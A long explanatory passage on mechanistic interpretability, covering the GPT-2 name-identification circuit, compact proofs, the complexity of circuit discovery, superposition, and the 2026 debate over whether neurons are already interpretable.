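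Lillicrap and Kording considered whether statistical physics could help, since a few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe a gas of countless atoms. But the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. Similarly, weights average out in random networks but not in trained ones. Lillicrap and Kording recommended studying the architecture and learning rules, which fit into a few pages of code. They did not claim to have proved that a compact description is impossible, and they allowed that someone might find one.

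Six years later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made a similar case against the whole field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers. They think a paragraph is unlikely to capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If one could, they add, the model could probably have been far smaller. They also argue that any summary leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying components for one task, but these performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and use them to monitor and adjust a model, without first reconstructing its mechanism.

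The addition network weakens the claim that a short explanation would imply a small model, because it has over 200,000 weights and its task takes one line of code. Training didn't have to find the smallest possible network, so a model's size gives only an upper limit on the length of its explanation. The Pizza network also shows that a short explanation can predict unusual cases, namely the nearly opposite pairs. Both points are limited, because people already had a short method for addition and have none for recognising a pedestrian.

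Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disagrees with critics about the field's record and writes that its success stories are multiplying quickly. Simon and colleagues respond to the demand for completeness by comparing a theory to a map, which would be of little use if it were as large and detailed as the world. They want a theory mostly of the training process, which is close to what Lillicrap and Kording recommended. But a map that leaves out detail is useful only if the detail doesn't matter for the map's purpose, and for safety it is often unclear in advance which details matter.

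### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

This dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could measure how much of a network an explanation covers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this proof is very long. An explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which inputs the network treats alike. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the shorter proof will guarantee less than the true accuracy.

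Gross and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no MLP, which reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees.

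| Proof strategy | Approximate arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for tightening the estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were generally stronger for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism for accuracy and simplicity.

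A proof is a much stricter test of an explanation than ablation. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the numbers, which their explanation treats as irrelevant, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%. A proof, however, has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value. This is a serious problem when small errors pass through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices, and a simple approximation of the final product has only a small error. But approximating each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine as badly as possible gives an error bound that is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the guarantee useless. The real errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues found no way to show this without multiplying out the matrices, and they suspect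 that such cancellation often has no short explanation.

The main mechanism in this small network can be described in a sentence, and much of the difficulty is in showing that everything else is harmless. Yip and colleagues extended the approach to the neurons of the addition networks, but a large language model has far more steps through which errors could build up. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, but this would give up the certainty of a proof.

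## The circuit GPT-2 uses to pick the right name

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a general-purpose language model trained on web text. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this ability to 26 of the heads and described what each group of them does. As far as they knew, this was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour in a language model from input to output.

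Researchers call the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the sentence. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to the correct name being about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of prompts.

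*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. The two figures may measure different things. A model can rank "Mary" above "John" but rank "the" above both, which counts as a success if only the two names are compared and a failure if the top word has to be "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, which leaves about half for other words.

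### From the repeated name to the answer

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one left. The circuit does something similar with seven groups of heads. In the table, layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2 and 4 | Record at each token which token came before it |
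| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0 and 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5 and 6 | Link the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | 7 and 8 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | 9 and 10 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | 10 and 11 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
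| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | 9 to 11 | Copy names, mainly when the name movers are missing |

The circuit finds the repetition in two ways. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", because a previous-token head has already recorded there that "John" came before. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, by raising the score of "went" after a second "John". In this circuit, they mainly provide the position of the first "John".

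The S-inhibition heads act at the last word, "to". They read the information about the repetition from the second "John" and add it to the residual stream at "to", where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers would otherwise attend to both names, but with this change they attend mostly to "Mary", which gets 0.59 of their attention on average. They raise the score of whichever name they attend to.

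The negative name movers make the model less likely to pick the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong.

### How patching established each step

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with the output it gives when the same sentence contains three unrelated names, and held every other attention head at its original value. The change could then reach only a chosen target, such as the final scores or the queries of the name movers. If the logit difference fell, the head was supplying the target with information that the task needs.

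When the target was the final scores, three heads caused a large fall, and the team called these the name movers. Two others caused a rise. To check that the three heads copy names, the team calculated from the weights what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The attention patterns alone would not have shown this, because a head can attend to a name without copying it.

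The next step was to find which heads affected the name movers' queries. Four did, called S-inhibition heads, and patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Repeating the procedure on the information that the S-inhibition heads read from the second "John" led back to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

Patching could also show what information passed between the groups. The S-inhibition heads might pass on the name to avoid, or its position in the sentence. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which repeats the same name but moves its first occurrence. Patching the S-inhibition outputs from this sentence into the original therefore supplies the same name but a different position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model ranked "John" above "Mary". Supplying a random name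 with the original position lowered it only to 2.45.

Wang and colleagues tested six such combinations and found that a short formula fits them:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. For the swapped sentence, it gives −1.32, compared with the measured −0.99. The formula gives position more than twice the weight of the name itself. Nobody could have guessed this from the model's answers to ordinary prompts, because the two signals always agree on them.

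The account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

### Heads that take over when others are missing

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads contribute more to the answer than any others. Path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads were now raising the score of the correct name. The team kept the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Four of them closely resemble the ordinary name movers, and the others are more varied; one mainly copies the wrong name. The negative name movers also reduced the logit difference less than before,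 and one of them began to increase it.

This effect, known as self-repair, makes ablation understate what a part does. A researcher who only ablated the name movers would conclude that they account for 5% of the behaviour, but the experiment measures their contribution minus whatever the other heads do to replace it. Path patching avoids some of this error because it holds the other attention heads at their original values, so they cannot adjust.

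Wang and colleagues suggest that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it does not learn to rely on any one part. They did not test this, and they describe the cause and the mechanism as unclear.

### How closely the circuit matches the model

Wang and colleagues set three standards for a circuit. One is faithfulness, which requires the circuit to perform the task about as well as the whole model. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

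A complete circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall equally in both, whichever heads are removed. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit's performance and the model's. But when they built subsets one part at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups in ways the researchers could not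 interpret.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. Every head passed, but some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It has 13 heads and leaves out the negative and backup name movers, yet its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's. By this measure it is at least as good as the circuit with 26 heads. Its weakness appears only when heads are removed, because the full model then does much better than the simpler circuit. When the hardest subsets of heads were removed, however, both circuits were about equally bad at matching the full model.

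The strongest practical test of the circuit is whether it predicts the model's mistakes. The circuit relies on finding the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

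The prediction was correct but incomplete. When both names appear twice, the rule "cross out any name that appears twice" eliminates both, yet the model still chose correctly 77% of the time, and the circuit does not explain how. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. The explanation may not apply to other models either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of these did not attend to the names.

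### What ablation puts in place of a missing part

The figure of 87% depends on what replaces the missing heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they used its average instead. An average over the original prompts would still contain information that helps with the task, so they took averages over prompts with three unrelated names. They averaged separately for each sentence template because the grammatical role of the fifth word, for example, varies between templates.

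The choice can matter a lot in the small network with neurons A and B, whose output is A − 2B. A researcher might propose that A alone is the circuit and ablate B.

| Inputs | Full network | B set to 0 | B set to its average, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The circuit is exactly right on three of the four inputs when B is set to zero, and on none when B is set to its average. When B is set to 1, its value when both inputs are on, only the last row is correct. Only the ablation method changed, so a faithfulness score depends on that method as well as on the circuit. Scores for two circuits are comparable only if the researchers used the same method for both, including the same choice of what to remove. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed heads at particular token positions, so a head could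 be in the circuit at the word "to" and outside it at every other word.

Averaging also limits what a circuit explains. When Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over prompts with unrelated names, they kept any information common to those prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John, but explains much less about how it recognises that a name should come next.

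### Several explanations for one network

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. The addition networks described earlier learned different algorithms when they had different architectures, but a single trained network can also support several explanations. The function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on has at least two natural descriptions:

- At least one input is on, and not both.
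- The first input is on without the second, or the second is on without the first.

The algorithms agree on all four inputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which one a network uses. Researchers usually find where the network stores an intermediate result, such as "both are on", and replace it with its value from another input. If the network's output always changes as the algorithm predicts, they say the algorithm is causally aligned with the network.

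Researchers applied these tests to networks trained on Boolean functions, which have only true-or-false inputs and outputs. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could align perfectly with the same network, and a single algorithm could align equally well with different parts of it. Some of these explanations are incompatible because they give the same network different intermediate steps.

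It is unclear how far this applies to a large model. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, so some candidate explanations that fit one task might be ruled out because they fail on another. But a larger network also has many more candidate explanations.

Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to predict a model's output, or change it by editing an activation, can use any explanation that reliably lets them do so. Having several explanations is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did. If a model rejects a loan application, one explanation might be the applicant's income and another their postcode, and a regulator would want to know which was true. Stricter tests, such as requiring several independent kinds of evidence for the same explanation, could narrow the choice.

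### The size of the search

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are 2^144, or about 2.2 × 10^43, possible circuits made of whole heads. Testing a billion of them per second would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Even if a researcher knew that the circuit had exactly 26 heads, about 3 × 10^28 possibilities would remain.

Wang and colleagues avoided this search by testing heads one at a time, which takes 144 experiments for each target. Self-repair is a problem for this shortcut because if two heads can each replace the other, removing either one changes nothing, and only removing both reveals their role. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, and the number keeps rising quickly for larger groups.

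A cleverer method might still search efficiently, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) uses complexity theory to show limits on how efficient it could be. A typical problem is to decide whether a network contains a sufficient circuit within a given size limit for a given input. A sufficient circuit is a part of the network that gives the same output as the whole network by itself. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it. But if P and NP are different, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of the problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposal can be hard.

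Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report that understanding a network through its circuits stays hard even after removing many practical obstacles, and that a roughly correct answer generally cannot be found efficiently either. Depth is part of the difficulty. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the related question of whether fixing a given set of a network's inputs determines its output, whatever the other inputs are. This is easy to check for a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, but intractable in the worst case for networks with several layers.

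The proofs rule out a general method that always works quickly, but they do not imply that a particular model is impossible to understand, because real networks need not be worst cases. Many scheduling problems are intractable in the same sense, yet companies can schedule flights and deliveries every day because the cases that arise in practice have structure that a good method can exploit. Training might give neural networks helpful structure too. The GPT-2 circuit is some evidence that it does, since a small team found it with a manageable number of experiments. But the team had no guarantee of finding the smallest circuit or every important part, and their completeness test showed that they had missed something.

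Researchers can also test for a weaker form of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives several definitions of a minimal circuit, from weak to strong. A weak one might require only that removing any single part breaks the circuit, which takes 26 tests for a circuit of 26 heads. A strong one requires that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network, which again takes the full search to check.

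AI agents might eventually do much of this searching, but the GPT-2 circuit is now a poor test of whether they can, because an agent that appears to discover it may only be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and gives some head numbers. GPT-5 also refers to published work on the circuit, but wrongly credits it to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. At least part of the answer therefore seems to come from memory.

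### The complexity gap theorem

A short explanation may exist even when it is hard to find. The "complexity gap" theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) seems to rule out such an explanation. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. The theorem holds that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different output from the model on at least one input.

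If the explanation matched the model on every input, the two would be the same function, so the explanation's program would also compute the model. The model's shortest program could then be no longer than the explanation's, which contradicts the assumption that the explanation was simpler.

This is correct, but it proves little about real explanations. The theorem does not limit how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or how often those inputs come up. An explanation could be wrong on one prompt in 10^47 and still satisfy the theorem. That would be good enough for most purposes, unless that prompt were a password that unlocked dangerous behaviour.

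The theorem also compares an explanation with the shortest program for what the model does, not with the model's size. Under the theorem, one line of code can therefore perfectly explain the addition network if the network answers every pair correctly. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program for a language model, and no general method can calculate it, so the theorem cannot show that a particular explanation is too short.

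Rao defines an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model's outputs. Such a function need not describe how the model works. The line of code for addition, for example, contains nothing about circles or angles, whereas the GPT-2 circuit is valuable mainly because it describes intermediate steps.

Rao presents a stronger result about functions that assign a random yes or no to every input. For almost any such function, the argument shows that every explanation shorter than about 18% of a full table of its answers is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims this for every explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which cannot be right. With inputs of 20 binary digits, the table has 1,048,576 entries. A program that stored all but 100 of them and answered "no" for the rest would be wrong on at most 100 inputs, or about 0.01%. In any case, a trained network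 is far from a random function, because it has learned regularities that make shorter descriptions possible.

Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate near particular inputs, rather than for the whole model. The GPT-2 circuit is similarly limited, since it covers one family of sentences.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites the theorem and argues for a stronger conclusion. Cheng reasons that if human-readable rules could fully describe a language model, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that follows if-then rules. Because expert systems were much weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such rules can exist for the abilities that make language models valuable. But the weakness of handwritten rules doesn't show that every possible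 set of rules would be too weak, and a set taken from a trained model could be vastly larger. At most, the argument suggests that there would be too many rules for a person to read, which is close to the view of Lillicrap and Kording. Cheng still sees value in interpretability research that aims for local causal understanding and tries to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

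## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

Wang and colleagues built their circuit from whole attention heads and left out the MLPs, which contain a transformer's neurons. An account of single neurons would be more detailed, but it would be readable only if most neurons had a job that a person could name. The best-known evidence that they don't is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic.

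Olah and colleagues could make sense of many neurons in InceptionV1. They could also interpret many of the connections, which showed how the network assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, or a car from wheels and windows. Polysemantic neurons make connections harder to interpret. If 4e:55 has a strong positive weight to a neuron in the next layer, the later neuron might detect cats, cars or both, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Olah and colleagues also described a car detector whose signal spread into a group of neurons that detected dogs, as though the network were storing the car feature in neurons that also had other uses.

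### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in networks small enough to draw. One of these networks compresses five numbers into two hidden units, then has to reproduce all five from those two. Each number stands for a feature, and the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero.

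When the features are sparse enough, training gives each of the five features its own direction in the plane of the two hidden units, instead of giving each unit one feature and ignoring the other three. The directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The network stores a feature by adding an arrow in that feature's direction, and reads a feature by measuring how far the sum of the stored arrows extends along that feature's direction. For a single arrow of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the direction being read.

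Suppose only feature 1 is on. Its reading is 1. The other four features are off, but the two neighbours still have readings of cos 72°, about 0.31, and the two on the far side have readings of cos 144°, about −0.81. These unwanted readings are interference. The output units are ReLUs, so the negative readings become zero, and a bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' readings as well. The bias also lowers feature 1's reading to 0.69, but arrows about 1.2 times as long, with a more negative bias to match, can bring it back to 1.

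The scheme fails when two features that aren't neighbours are on together. The arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow, of length 0.62, that points exactly at feature 2. After the bias, the output for feature 2 is 0.31 and every other output is zero. The model therefore shows feature 2 as on when it is off, and misses features 1 and 3.

If each of the five features is on 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in only about 2% of inputs. A network that kept two features and ignored three would miss something in about 14% of inputs, so the pentagon is the better arrangement. If each feature is on half the time, two or more are on together in 81% of inputs, and the network keeps only two. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues describe the switch between storing features separately and storing them in superposition as a phase change.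 Other numbers of features and dimensions produce triangles, tetrahedrons and other shapes. They thought it "very unclear" how much of this would generalise to real networks.

In the pentagon, neither hidden unit can be interpreted by itself. If feature 1 lies along the first unit's axis, that unit is at 1 for feature 1, at 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and at −0.81 for features 3 and 4. A value of 0.31 could mean feature 2, feature 5 or a faint feature 1. The network would also work just as well if the pentagon were rotated by any angle, because the readings depend only on the angles between the arrows. The mix of features in each unit is therefore an accident of training, and studying the unit would never reveal a reason for it. If real neurons are like this, researchers first have to recover the hidden directions, usually by training a second network such as a sparse autoencoder.

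Early results from language models seemed to confirm the problem. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still describe polysemantic neurons in language models as widespread.

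### The V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that he and others had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, writes that he opened the familiar grid of cat and car images, spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have this shape.

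A good description should also predict how the neuron responds to images its writer didn't have in mind. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the noses of bullet trains and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "Cats and cars" would not have predicted any of this. However, the V shape is a less obvious fit for the cat legs in the 2020 description, and examples chosen to illustrate a hypothesis are weaker evidence than a test on random images. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The V shape therefore explains why one neuron responds to both, but someone who wants to predict its responses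 may still need to know about cats and cars.

Cammarata also reinterprets the car detector that spread into dog neurons. Superposition would require some later neuron to recover the car signal from that combination, and he found none that does. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they contained "pr" too.

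Superposition groups unrelated things because they rarely occur together, while recursive generalization groups related things. Related groupings are better for interpretability, but a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. Someone who knew only that a neuron detected "iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself". They would need to know the neuron's history or look at a wide range of examples.

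The retrained networks are better evidence because the two hypotheses imply different results for them. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools for visualising what neurons respond to. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using later architectural improvements that other engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

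He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks used superposition when they ran out of neurons, single neurons in the small ones should have responded to unrelated things. Cammarata found that they covered broader categories instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had several neurons for particular cars. This is a strong result if other people agree with his judgements of what is "easily interpretable". However, the network sorts photographs into categories, which is a much narrower job than predicting text.

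### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation in such a model can be positive or negative, and he counts the two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

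Counting poles makes a network look easier to interpret than counting neurons does, because a neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two single-job poles. If 90% of poles had one job and the poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole.

Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. One neuron fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and another fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. The figure also depends on whether an auditor counts related things, such as similar idioms in two languages, as one job or two. Counting only strong activations, in small samples, he puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He included a figure because early reviewers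 wanted a rough number, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Researchers who read neurons directly have long lacked an agreed threshold. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) lists this among the reasons the field moved to other methods, along with mixed meanings and readings that didn't carry over from one study to the next. The paper also gives reasons to return to reading neurons. It requires no second trained network, and a researcher can remove the neurons to test what they do, or repeat the reading on another version of the model.

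The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, because the model, the tools and the standard all changed between 2023 and 2026. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, using GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata took a random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. If he used the same standard for Qwen3-32B, most of the rise since 2023 comes from the tools and the standard, and the newer model accounts for about 20 points at most. How much of the rise reflects better understanding depends on whether the new standard is too lenient.

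Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told reporters that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard for features, a causal test, and still regard individual neurons as often polysemantic.

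Goodfire also has a financial interest in the answer. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). Its stated aim is to let people understand, debug and design AI like written software, which would be much easier if neurons were readable. But Cammarata is criticising a theory he helped to establish, and he published enough detail for others to check parts of his case.

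### How many neurons a token needs

Even if every neuron had one clear function, a person couldn't follow a calculation that used all of them at once. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Curt Tigges and others, November 2026), measures how many neurons the model needs. The team kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer on each token, set the rest to zero, and recorded how much the model's loss rose.

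Tigges and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One shared expert processes every token. The researchers left the shared expert untouched and kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%. The loss rose by only 2.9%. By this measure, more than nine-tenths of those neurons hardly matter on any given token. However, the loss is an average, so a small rise could hide large changes on a few tokens.

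There is also evidence from outside Goodfire. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Many researchers had assumed that neuron circuits would be much larger. With two changes to the usual method, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits that were as small and as faithful as the feature circuits. They then used neurons to trace circuits and tested which ones caused the model's behaviour. This result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what a neuron means, so it also doesn't show that the neurons in a circuit are readable.

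The companion paper tested a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous group, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. As models got larger, the share of neurons they needed fell. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many on each token. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which have no experts.

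| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The group also disputes the figure of 7.8%. When they counted the shared expert in Goodfire's model, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% when they ranked all the neurons together. Another doubt is that neurons in experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens into similar groups with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which means that much of the apparent selectivity in those models comes from sorting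 the tokens first. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not carry over.

These measurements do not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because a network could need 286,000 neurons for each token and every one of them could be readable. The group has announced a separate study that will label neurons to test the 90% directly. Both teams set the neurons they left out to zero, and as with the GPT-2 circuit, a different replacement might give a different count.

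### Compression in the residual stream

The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors raises a different objection, that the compression happens in the residual stream and not in the neurons. If she is right, clean neurons are not evidence against superposition. An earlier LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, draws the same distinction. Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, and a polysemantic neuron is only one possible symptom.

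The two hidden units in the toy model resemble a residual stream more than an MLP, because the network doesn't apply a ReLU to them and rotating the pentagon doesn't change the output. Rotating an MLP's activations would change the output, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. A neuron can therefore be a natural unit in a way that a single number in the residual stream is not. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) makes this argument mathematically, proving that in its model of neural coding, the best code gives each neuron a single meaning if activations cannot be negative and activity is penalized.

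MLPs also have far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but they all read from and write to a residual stream with 1,600 numbers per token. At most 1,600 directions in the stream can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' directions have to overlap. There is direct evidence of such crowding in models' output layers, which hold one vector for each token in the vocabulary, or tens of thousands of vectors in a few thousand dimensions. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore at MIT examined these layers in open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. They found that every token was represented and that the vectors overlapped. The overlap was inversely proportional to the model's width, as the theory of superposition predicts.

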